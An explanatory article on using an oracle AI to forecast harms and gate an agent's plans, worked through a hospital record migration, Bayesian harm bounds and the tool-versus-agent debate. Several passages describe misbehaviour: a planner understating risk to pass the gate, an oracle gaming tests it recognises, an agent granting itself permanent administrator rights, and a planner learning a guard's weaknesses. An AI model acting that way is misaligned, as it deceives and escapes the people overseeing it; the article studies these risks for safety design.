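# Using an oracle AI to check the plans of an agent AI

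## What does it mean for an oracle to check an agent's plan?

An oracle AI is a system that answers questions and takes no other action. An AI agent sends commands, edits files or moves a machine to reach a goal that someone has given it. Several research groups have proposed pairing the two, so that the agent suggests a plan but nothing runs until the oracle has predicted the consequences and those consequences satisfy a rule. The plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches for different circumstances.

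*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard definition of an Oracle AI, which "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The paper considers a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, and concludes that limiting it in this way might make it safer but would leave it potentially dangerous. The name is older than the paper. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) mentions that someone proposes "the Oracle AI strategy" every now and then, and *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the web forum LessWrong, credits Bostrom with coining the term. The entry distinguishes an advisor, which works out what people ought to do, from a predictor, which gives probabilities for future data. An oracle that checks plans is close to a predictor. So is the Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and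 colleagues, 2026), whose designers want it to have no stake in the outcomes it forecasts.

### The five parts, and a hospital that moves its records

A hospital has to move its appointment records to a new server and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent proposes four steps:

1. Freeze new bookings on the booking site.
2. Copy the records to the new server.
3. Switch the booking site to the new server.
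4. Delete the old copy.

The two outcomes the hospital counts as harm are lost appointments and patient records exposed to people with no right to see them. Its staff don't know whether the copying tool skips some records, or whether an outside clinic still books its patients directly into the old server, as it used to. If it does, freezing the booking site would not stop those bookings.

Five parts handle the proposal. The planner submits the four steps. The oracle uses the plan and the hospital's records of its systems to predict what would happen if the steps ran. The harm specification is a list of outcomes that count as harmful, used to identify the harmful ones among the predictions. The gate is a rule that compares the predicted chance of harm with a limit and then allows the plan, blocks it or sends it back. The executor is the program that holds the passwords, and it runs only the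 commands that the gate has allowed.

Suppose the hospital has set a limit of 5 per cent for each harm. For the plan above, the oracle returns a 12 per cent chance of lost appointments and less than 1 per cent for exposed records. The gate sends the plan back with the reason attached: step 4 would destroy anything the tool had skipped or the clinic had written in the meantime. The planner revises the plan before anyone has touched a record.

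Sending a plan back for revision is often better than refusing it, because a bad plan may serve a legitimate purpose, such as getting the hospital the new server it needs. Gates for current agents already work this way, though not all of them forecast anything. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use software tools, rule-based checks intercept each tool call and pass it, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, the call stays blocked and a human receives an alert with the full history. The guard in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets safe actions proceed, refuses harmful tasks and returns partly unsafe plans with guidance for revision.

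To check a plan, the oracle needs a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that without a world model, one can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas people often care about outcomes. For example, the command that deletes the old copy is the same whether the new copy is complete or half empty, so a rule that inspected only the commands would miss the difference. The paper does not require the world model to be complete, but the model must be detailed enough to represent the harms. A model that tracks only how many records sit on each server can represent a lost appointment but not an exposed record, because it contains nothing about who can read each record.

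The five parts are roles, and one program may fill more than one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which uses the world model to check whether the agent meets the specification. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictor, the safety constraints and the gate as separate terms, but the predictor takes the constraints as input, so a single model forecasts the outcome and judges it in one answer.

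### Prediction, judgement and permission

Even when one program does several of these jobs, each can fail separately. If the oracle overlooks the outside clinic, it will forecast that the appointments stay intact, and the plan will pass even if the harm specification is flawless and the gate is strict.

Suppose the oracle correctly forecasts that the copying tool will leave a temporary file open to every employee, but the harm specification covers only exposure to outsiders. The check will not flag the forecast as harmful. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that "state prediction is not equivalent to risk prediction." The guard it describes, built for agents that operate computers, therefore tests each forecast against explicit safety policies.

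Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give this separation a mathematical form. Write s for the present state, a for the action under consideration, s′ for a possible next state, and H = 1 for the event that harm occurs. In slightly simplified form,

P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The term P(s′ | s, a) is the forecast: how likely the action is to lead to that state. The term P_harm(H = 1 | s′) is the judgement: how likely that state is to count as harmful. An error in the judgement spoils the total however good the forecast is, and the reverse holds too.

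To judge whether a plan is harmful, an oracle also has to consider how the plan handles the risks involved. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) reports separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the case is unsafe, since an agent may recognise a risk and handle it correctly. For example, a clinic that still writes to the old server is a source of risk, but the plan removes the danger to its bookings if it redirects the clinic before copying starts.

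Permission can fail even when the forecast and the judgement are sound. The limit may be too lax, or nothing may block an action that fails the check. Zhao and colleagues distinguish systems in which the agent treats the forecast as advice and chooses its own action from systems in which an action that fails the check cannot run. If the hospital's planner holds the passwords itself, it can act without the oracle's approval, so the forecast is only advice. A good result on a safety test also does not by itself show that the oracle predicted anything correctly, because Zhao and colleagues found that safety gains could persist even when they deliberately corrupted the forecasts.

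### Where the 12 per cent comes from

The oracle gives a conditional probability, the chance that appointments will be lost if the executor runs these four steps. This differs from the overall chance that the hospital loses appointments next month, whether or not the executor runs the plan. A second forecast, for leaving the records where they are, is a useful comparison because old servers lose data too.

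To arrive at such a number, the oracle has to weigh the facts it doesn't know. A hypothesis is one possible combination of answers to those unknowns, so two yes-or-no facts make four hypotheses. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Suppose the copying tool has a 90 per cent chance of copying everything, the clinic has a 20 per cent chance of still writing to the old server, and the two facts are independent. Someone then reads the server's log and finds no entry from the clinic in the past month. The chance of finding no entry would be 10 per cent if the clinic still used the server and 100 per cent if it had stopped. To get the posteriors, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

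| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior after reading the log | Appointments lost if the four steps run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy, clinic has stopped | 72% | 87.8% | No |
| Full copy, clinic still writes | 18% | 2.2% | Yes |
| Partial copy, clinic has stopped | 8% | 9.8% | Yes |
| Partial copy, clinic still writes | 2% | 0.2% | Yes |

The probabilities in the rows that end in loss add up to 28 per cent before anyone reads the log and 12 per cent after. Most of the remaining risk comes from the copying tool, and the log contains no evidence about that tool.

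In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory of the world. One of them is right, but nobody can tell which. Each member gives a probability of harm, and the committee's forecast is the average, with more weight for the more plausible theories. Because this average can mislead when the correct member is in the minority, they propose using a cautious theory that is still plausible. Their proposal also depends on the true theory being on the committee from the start. The hospital's table has the same weakness, since none of its four rows describes the real situation if a second clinic writes to the old server and nobody has thought of it.

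A gate that acts on such forecasts can pass a harmful plan (a missed harm) or stop a harmless one (a false block). With a limit of 5 per cent, the gate stops the hospital's plan, although nothing would have gone wrong in about 88 cases out of 100. With a limit of 15 per cent, it passes the plan, and about 12 such moves in 100 lose appointments. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both.

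Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many harmful plans an oracle misses. If 5 plans in 100 are harmful, an oracle that approves every plan is right 95 times but misses all 5 harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in recorded agent runs, with fairly high accuracy but weak detection of risky cases.

### Critics, sandboxes and monitors

An oracle forecasts how likely a plan is to go wrong, and people can test its forecasts against what happens. If it gives each of a hundred similar plans a 12 per cent chance of going wrong, they can count the failures and see whether there were about a dozen. A critic instead comments on a plan's quality. It may call the hospital's plan clumsy or complain that it includes no backup. The complaint may be fair, but later events do not settle whether a plan was clumsy.

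A sandbox runs an action in a copy of the environment. The hospital could move a thousand test records to a spare server and see how many arrive. The oracle can use this observation as evidence about the copying tool, but the test provides no evidence about the outside clinic, which does not write to the spare server.

A monitor watches the agent carry out the plan and raises an alarm or stops the run. It has access to what actually happens, including the clinic's entries. Monitoring may be enough for the first three steps, because staff can reverse them, but an alarm during the deletion comes too late.

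Some guards judge an action before it runs but look only at the present state. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and a proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Chen and colleagues call such guards reactive and describe a case they would probably miss. An agent setting up a software project tried to change the Python version of the whole machine, although a separate environment for the project would have been enough. The change looks like a harmless upgrade when it is proposed, but it breaks package managers and system services that depend on the old version, and recovery may require a full reinstallation.

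### One check for the plan, or one for each step

An oracle can check the whole plan before the agent starts, or check each action just before the agent takes it. Bengio and colleagues (2024) run their guardrail at every step. Chen and colleagues also score each candidate action, and when no candidate is safe enough, they have the agent revise its overall plan as well.

Checking step by step lets the oracle use evidence from earlier steps that did not exist when the planner made its proposal. Suppose the hospital counts the records on both servers as soon as copying ends and the counts match, and that a partial copy would produce a match only one time in twenty. The chance of loss then falls from 12 per cent to 3, which is below the limit of 5 for the deletion.

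Small risks add up over a run, though. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues calculate that twenty-five actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of harm, together carry about a 93 per cent chance of harm, so a limit that looks strict for one action can be very loose for a plan. An action that passes its own check may also be followed by one that does damage. Zhao and colleagues gave agents forecasts that a sandbox had verified for the current action, and safety violations still occurred later in the run. Stopping a plan halfway can also cause problems. If the gate halts the hospital's move after step 1, patients cannot book until someone resolves the issue.

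Checking the whole plan avoids that kind of stranding, but the oracle has to predict further ahead. Branches in the plan make this easier. The planner could rewrite its proposal so that the executor compares the counts as soon as copying ends, deletes the old copy only if they match, and otherwise keeps it and calls a technician. The forecast for lost appointments would then drop from 12 per cent to 2.7 per cent before anything has run, and the gate would pass the plan. The oracle has no new information, but the deletion now depends on whether the counts match, which the original plan ignored. Most of the remaining risk comes from the outside clinic, because a count taken right after copying cannot include what the clinic writes the next day.

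## Does separating the predictor from the planner make the system safer?

The hospital could have asked the planner itself how likely its four steps were to lose appointments. There are three arguments for asking a second system instead. The planner may gain from a wrong answer, a plan may be easier to judge than to find, and developers can train the two systems on different data and for different objectives.

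A planner that forecasts its own risks could gain by understating them. Suppose developers train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. It gets 1 point for a move that loses no appointments, loses 3 points if appointments go missing, and gets nothing if the gate blocks the move. The gate relies on the planner's own forecast and blocks any plan with more than a 5 per cent risk of losing appointments. If the planner reports the true risk of 12 per cent, the gate blocks the plan and the planner earns nothing. If it reports 4 per cent, the plan runs and the planner earns 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 3 = 0.52 points on average. Training therefore strengthens the habit of reporting 4 per cent. The penalty for lost appointments would have to exceed about 7.3 points before reporting the true risk earned more.

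An oracle doesn't face that choice if developers score it on accuracy alone. One common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a loss and 0 for no loss. For a plan that causes a loss 12 times in 100, a forecast of 12 per cent has an average penalty of 0.106, compared with 0.112 for a forecast of 4 per cent.

A second program does not guarantee this. If the oracle is another copy of the planner, or earns reward for every move it lets through, the bad incentive returns. Rob Wiblin raised such a case when he interviewed Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026. He said Anthropic had its Mythos model monitor Mythos, and asked why anyone who distrusts a model would trust it to monitor itself. Bengio agreed, and elsewhere in the interview he compared a dishonest monitor to a corruptible prison guard.

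Different training also helps against unintentional mistakes. Suppose the planner and the oracle each overlook something like the outside clinic in one job out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it in one job out of a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, both overlook it in one job out of ten. But Bengio's proposal changes the training objective more than the data. His predictor would learn from the same raw text as current models, with labels to distinguish people's claims from established facts. If no document mentions the clinic, both systems are likely to overlook it.

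### The tool AI exchange of 2012

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One of his complaints was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this complaint.

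Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one for the driver to follow, adjust or ignore. He wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action A that would maximise a parameter P, given data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and other actions that score well. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can have the system summarise instead of execute. The tool is not instructed to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary. He contrasted tools with the Oracle AI of earlier discussions, which he understood as a confined system with goals of its own.

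The safety of this arrangement comes partly from the person who reviews the plans. *Tools versus agents*, a post about Karnofsky's distinction, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans. One is to kill all humans, which any reviewer would reject, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argued that real plans would not be so easy to sort. Karnofsky had written out his idea as a short program that loops through all possible actions, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that no planner can examine every action, and that even route planners take shortcuts. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search can be. Anyone can check whether a sequence of moves solves the cube, but it took 15 years to prove that some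 position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. To improve on such results, a planner would have to do original research and write its own programs. The plan it returned would depend on both the goal and how it searched.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could understand the results. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the people who asked may be unable to verify that the protein folds as claimed. Making "understandable" part of the goal creates a new problem, because the system may then choose explanations for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient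 that death is certain and near because it predicts that the patient will then die by suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that a fixed procedure with no goal could do the explaining. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would keep adjusting the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, using internal models whose meaning nobody knows, so a question about the policy's effect on a hospital would not refer to anything in those models.

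Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their posts suggest. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky said he did not completely deny that tools and agents differ in safety. He claimed that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. In his reply, he also conceded that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

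### When a machine does the checking

Karnofsky's separation of the two instructions still works if a machine does the checking, since the planner's second step can be to submit action A to the oracle. Using a separate oracle even improves on his sketch, in which the same program searches for actions and makes the predictions that people rely on. But it replaces the driver with a gate that stops only the harms in its specification, whereas a driver can reject a route for any reason, including one that nobody wrote down in advance.

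Yudkowsky's worry about explanations is much weaker here, because the gate uses a number and there is no report for a person to misread. In the disease example, the system exploits the patient's reaction to the answer, whereas a gate responds to a number by a rule that its designers chose. The hospital still has to decide whether to trust the oracle, whose reasoning may be as hard to follow as the plan. Even a good record of forecasting server moves is weak evidence that the oracle will forecast the results of a new kind of plan well.

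His point about search is still as serious. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* develops it in a paraphrased dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth about an imagined list of all the plans that might cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Wentworth argues that most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources in ways that conflict with human values. That would be true whether an agent or an oracle produced the list, so he thinks the danger lies in the choice of plan. People who inspected the plans themselves might not recognise the bad ones, and they would have to read a great many to find a good one.

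A machine can read all the plans, but then its error rate matters. Suppose only 1 plan in 1,000 is harmless, and the oracle rejects 99 per cent of the harmful plans and approves 90 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it approves about ten harmful ones and at most one harmless one, so more than nine in ten approved plans are harmful. If 95 per cent of the plans are harmless instead, only about one in 1,700 approved plans is harmful.

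So it matters which tasks resemble Wentworth's list. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had debated Yudkowsky on these questions, replied that the same argument clearly fails if one replaces "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". He was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy, but said the post had not shown whether it works for curing cancer. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times as much. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement to settle this. Moving a hospital's records is entangled with the world but not very hard, and most plans for it are probably clumsy at worst.

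A design by Eli, a contributor to the same forum, also puts a model of the user between the planning module and the user. The planning module simulates hundreds or millions of plans, and the model ranks them before the user sees the best. It ranks plans by how much the user will like them, because ranking by the chance of approval would favour plans that deceive the user. Even so, Eli lists as an unsolved problem that the planning module could find blind spots in the model.

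### Is a plan easier to judge than to find?

Judging a solution seems much easier than finding one, both for a Rubik's Cube and for a mathematical proof. In a fully written-out proof, every line is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Suppose a proof has 1,000 lines and its author had ten options at each. The author faced 10 to the power of 1,000 possible sequences, but the checker has only 1,000 steps to verify and need not know how the author found them. Any trick would have to appear in some line, where the checker can catch it. The proof is therefore its own certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that some oracle answers are easy to check in this way.

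Even here, checking answers only the question that someone wrote down. Yudkowsky made this point about safety proofs in his reply to Karnofsky, saying that most of the burden is in proving the right thing.

The cube also illustrates the limit of this advantage. It is easy to confirm that twenty moves solve a position, but much harder to confirm that no shorter solution exists, because that means ruling out every shorter sequence. The claim that a plan will move the records is like the first of these, but the claim that it will harm nobody is closer to the second, because it rules out every way the plan could cause harm.

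Only part of the hospital's plan is easy to check. If the records on the two servers match, the copy is complete. But the plan doesn't mention the outside clinic, and ruling out lost appointments takes more knowledge than writing the plan did. A technician could write the four steps in a few minutes, while the oracle needs to know every system that writes to the old server, every person who relies on it, and what each of them will do during the move.

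The planner can narrow the gap by supplying evidence, such as the old server's list of accounts with write permission. The oracle could then check each one. This makes the question finite if the list is complete and nobody shares a password. The check would still miss effects that don't pass through those accounts, such as a receptionist giving up on the frozen booking site and writing appointments on paper.

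Harm is also hard to define formally enough for a proof checker. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called it essentially impossible to write a formula that distinguishes harm from no harm where people and society are involved. His oracle would instead estimate the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. If a description of harm is ambiguous, the oracle's forecast should move away from 0 and 100 per cent, and the gate would probably reject the request.

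The oracle has one advantage over the planner because it can decline to approve a plan whenever it is unsure, while the planner has to produce one that works. Declining more often also means blocking more acceptable plans. The oracle can be useful without understanding a plan as well as the planner does, as long as it recognises when it doesn't understand the plan well enough.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

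Even a safe oracle may eventually be turned into an agent. Gwern argues that competition pushes tools towards agency because agents are faster and more intelligent.

The argument from speed is that human oversight slows machines down. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. People also become worse checkers as the machine improves. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided who won.

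The argument from intelligence is that acting helps a system think. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run can learn more from less data and computation. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so once it has enough experience to know when to refrain, it should do at least as well as a tool.

Pairing an agent with an oracle largely relieves the first pressure, because the hospital gets its agent and a fast machine replaces the slow human. The second pressure now applies to the oracle, which would forecast better if it could query the server's log, count records or run a trial copy. Each of these permissions would make it a little more like an agent. Karnofsky's answer was that a tool should treat its data as fixed, apart from a few simple collection methods that people have judged safe, and should recommend further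 data collection instead of carrying it out. That rule would allow the oracle to read the log but not to run a trial copy on the live server.

*Tools want to become agents* (2014) points out that a tool AI is one of its controller's most useful resources, so the best plan it can find may be to use the AI as an agent. For example, the hospital's planner might add a fifth step that gives itself permanent administrator rights, to make future moves faster. Granting those rights wouldn't lose any appointments or expose any records, so the gate would pass the step unless the oracle also forecast what the planner would later do with them.

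People hand over control without being prompted. A system administrator who commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said he routinely builds something that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), drew the opposite conclusion from competitive pressure. He argued that people will always be tempted by some more powerful and less safe design, so society will eventually need an enforceable agreement, and oracles are a good place to stop. A rule that allows an advanced AI only to put pixels on a screen is clear, and outside auditors might be able to verify compliance. A technical barrier would also separate the permitted systems from the forbidden ones, whereas a rogue employee could easily make a cautious agent stop asking permission. Meanwhile,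 oracles could advise people on building better oracles or safe agents. Byrnes offered these arguments with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that the post has some errors and does not reflect his current thinking.

Byrnes's argument, applied to the hospital, supports using the oracle but not pairing it with the agent. An auditor can verify that the oracle's only output is a forecast sent to the gate. But the agent already exists, so an employee who switches off the gate has the system that Byrnes wanted a barrier against.

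### Answers chosen for truth and answers chosen for effect

One could object that the oracle is already an agent. A forecast of 12 per cent stops the move and a forecast of 4 per cent starts it, so the oracle's answers control what happens to the records.

An agent selects outputs for their effects, so a change in how people respond changes which output serves its goal, whereas an oracle that works as intended selects outputs for their accuracy. If the hospital raises its risk limit from 5 to 15 per cent, the oracle still forecasts a 12 per cent risk for the same plan, although the gate now lets the plan through. A system that selected answers to get plans approved would report 4 per cent under the 5 per cent limit, but would have no need to understate the risk under the 15 per cent limit. The hospital could test for this by varying the limit and checking whether the forecasts change, though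 a system that recognised the test could pass it.

The distinction between predictor and planner is less clear when an answer affects what it predicts. If a forecast of lost bookings leaks and patients rush to rebook elsewhere, the forecast may help cause the losses it predicts. Several different answers could each prove accurate once people react to them, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle gives.

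Whether the separation makes the system safer also depends on the question put to the predictor. To answer "What would happen if the executor ran these four steps?", the predictor only has to forecast the results of a plan that came from elsewhere. But it has to produce a plan to answer "Which commands should the executor run?" If the executor then runs whatever comes back, the predictor is doing the planner's job, even if its designers trained it only to give true answers.

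### One predictor as both planner and guard

Bengio wants to use that second possibility. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, he presented predictors without goals as guardrails for agents and as a first step towards safe ones. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose actions. Wiblin remarked that critics of the plan had once objected that this made an oracle too easy to turn into an agent.

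A hospital could do it with a program of four instructions:

1. Collect a thousand candidate plans.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each plan is to move the records and how likely it is to cause each harm.
3. Discard every plan whose predicted harm exceeds the limit.
4. Run the remaining plan with the best chance of success.

This is close to Karnofsky's loop, except that the last step is "execute" instead of "report". Some of the separation remains, because the goal and the limit are in code that an auditor can read, and the predictor's answers can be the same whether they go to this program or to a screen. But the whole system is still an agent, and it favours plans that the predictor's errors make look better than they are.

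It is also unclear whether the code would be the only source of agency. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, whatever their engineers intend. Bengio would avoid this by training the predictor without reinforcement learning, so the disagreement is partly about whether a predictor can become very capable that way.

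This program gives up the independent check that a second system would provide. If the predictor wrongly believes that the outside clinic has stopped using the old server, that mistake both raises its estimate of success and lowers its estimate of harm.

Bengio prefers a single network for a different reason. A planner that someone else trains by reinforcement learning might learn from past rejections how to get around the guard, and he called the fully adversarial case hopeless because no guard is perfect. If the developers train both roles together, they can keep the planning part from exploiting areas where the guard is unsure. He claimed that the resulting agent would have a vanishingly small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. This claim does not cover people misusing the agent. He also said that the agent was recent work he had not yet discussed much.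 In his summary of the interview, Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and fear that it will come too late to matter.

Joint training protects against a planner that learns the guard's weaknesses, while separate training protects against mistakes that both would otherwise share. The hospital could get both protections by having a separately trained oracle also check the jointly trained agent's plans. Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed. Bengio broadly agreed, though he thought a guard that only predicts harm could work with less.

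## How does a prediction of harm become a decision to allow or block?

The hospital's gate uses the simplest rule, which is to block any plan with a predicted probability of harm above 5 per cent. The limit depends on how bad harm is compared with how good success is. If a successful plan is worth 1 point and a harmful one is worth −19, a plan with a 5 per cent chance of harm is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0 points on average, the same as doing nothing. If a harmful plan were worth −99 points, the limit would be 1 per cent.

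*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail that raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses the limit, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. For example, staff may disagree about whether an appointment moved to another day counts as lost. The guardrail would then raise a warning about a plan that moves appointments, even if most staff didn't count them as lost.

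### When the hypotheses disagree

After the move, the hospital wants to merge duplicate patient records, and the agent proposes running a matching program over the whole database. Harm now means merging the records of two different patients. Nobody at the hospital knows how the program decides that two records belong to the same person, so the oracle considers three hypotheses.

| The program compares | Posterior | Chance of harm if the plan runs | Posterior × chance of harm |
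|---|---|---|---|
| Patient numbers | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Names and birth dates | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Names only | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

The last column adds up to an averaged forecast of about 3.5 per cent, so a gate with a limit of 5 per cent allows the plan. But the risk isn't close to 3.5 per cent under any of the hypotheses. The plan is either very safe or quite dangerous, and a phone call to the vendor might show which.

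The average is also sensitive to small errors in the posterior. If the posterior were 4 per cent instead of 2 for the names-only hypothesis, and 88 per cent instead of 90 for the first hypothesis, the average would be 5.3 per cent and the gate would block the plan.

When many users rely on the same program, the average risk does not show how likely they are to be harmed together. Suppose twenty hospitals run it. If each faced an independent 3.5 per cent risk, an average of 0.7 hospitals would suffer harm, and more than three would rarely be harmed. The average is the same if all twenty depend on the same unknown fact, which is whether the program compares only names. But there is then a 2 per cent chance that it does, in which case about eighteen hospitals suffer harm.

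For a single decision, the average is still a sensible number to weigh against the benefits if the posterior is accurate. But it doesn't give an upper limit on the risk under whichever hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues look for such a limit in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Always using the most pessimistic hypothesis would provide one, but a single far-fetched hypothesis could then block every plan, so they consider only plausible ones.

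### The bound for independent observations

In their paper in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio and colleagues call a hypothesis a theory and write it as τ. A theory assigns probabilities to possible observations, and the true theory, τ*, generates them. Z₁:ₜ stands for the first t observations. P(τ) is a theory's prior and P(τ | Z₁:ₜ) is its posterior. The context x is the present state and the action being considered, and each theory gives a probability of harm in that context, P(H = 1 | x, τ, Z₁:ₜ). The oracle can compute these probabilities for any theory, but it doesn't know which theory is τ*.

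The easier case is independent data, where every observation comes from the same distribution and none affects the next, as with repeated throws of a die. By Proposition 3.1, if the true theory has a prior above zero and no two theories describe the same distribution, the posterior of the true theory approaches 100 per cent as observations accumulate. From some number of observations N onwards, the true theory therefore has the highest posterior. Intuitively, observations favour the theory that generated them, on average, over any rival. The proof applies a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949.

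How soon this happens depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose an event happens half the time. If a rival theory puts the chance at 90 per cent, its probability relative to the correct theory's falls by a factor of 100 after about nine observations on average. If the rival puts it at 60 per cent, this takes about 225 observations.

To get a bound on harm, the oracle multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. The paper calls this cautious theory τ̃. Proposition 3.3 states that, from N observations onwards,

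P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z₁:ₜ) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, Z₁:ₜ).

The true risk is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate, because the true theory has the highest posterior by then. Another theory can match or beat the true theory's product only by giving at least as high a probability of harm.

The last column of the table gives the products for the matching program. The names-only theory has the largest product, so the bound is 90 per cent and the gate blocks the plan.

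The weakness of this result is that nobody knows whether N has been reached. Suppose the names-only theory had a posterior of 1 per cent and the first theory had 91 per cent. The names-only theory's product would fall to 0.9 per cent, the names-and-birth-dates theory would have the highest product at 1.6 per cent, and the bound would be 20 per cent. If the program did compare only names, the true risk would be 90 per cent, far above the bound.

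### The bound for dependent observations

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions change what it observes next. The paper's second group of results therefore covers theories that assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations. In this setting, the true theory's posterior probability may never approach 100 per cent, but it is unlikely to fall close to zero.

To see why, suppose a coin is fair and the only rival theory gives heads an 80 per cent chance. Both theories start with a probability of 50 per cent. After one throw, the true theory's posterior probability falls to 38 per cent if the coin lands heads, or rises to 71 per cent if it lands tails. 1 divided by the theory's probability therefore starts at 2 and becomes 2.6 after heads or 1.4 after tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

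Lemma 4.1 shows that this inverse never rises on average, whatever the theories are. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. By an inequality Jean Ville published in 1939, a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching ten times its starting value, people could profit on average by buying the share and waiting.

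If the inverse of the posterior is unlikely to become very large, the posterior is unlikely to become very small. By Proposition 4.2, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, where δ is the error level, the greatest chance of failure that the user accepts. For example, if the fair-coin theory is true and has a prior of 50 per cent, and the error level is 10 per cent, its posterior has at least a 90 per cent chance of never falling below 5 per cent.

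The weak harm bound, Proposition 4.3, follows directly. The paper now numbers the theories with an index i and writes i* for the number of the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t and in every context x,

P(H = 1 | x, i*, Z₁:ₜ) ≤ the largest value over i of [P(i | Z₁:ₜ) × P(H = 1 | x, i, Z₁:ₜ)] ÷ [δ × P(i*)].

The products in the numerator are the same as before. The true theory's posterior is at least δ × P(i*) (Proposition 4.2), so dividing its product by that amount gives a result at least as large as the true risk. The bound is the largest such result over all theories, so it is also at least as large as the true risk. But the divisor is often tiny, which can push the bound above 100 per cent and make it useless.

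Dropping implausible theories altogether gives a tighter bound. The oracle ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. By Proposition 4.4 (true theory dominance), if α is smaller than δ × P(i*), the kept set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the combined posterior never exceeds 100 per cent, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is kept, and by Proposition 4.2 the true theory's posterior stays above α with at least that probability.

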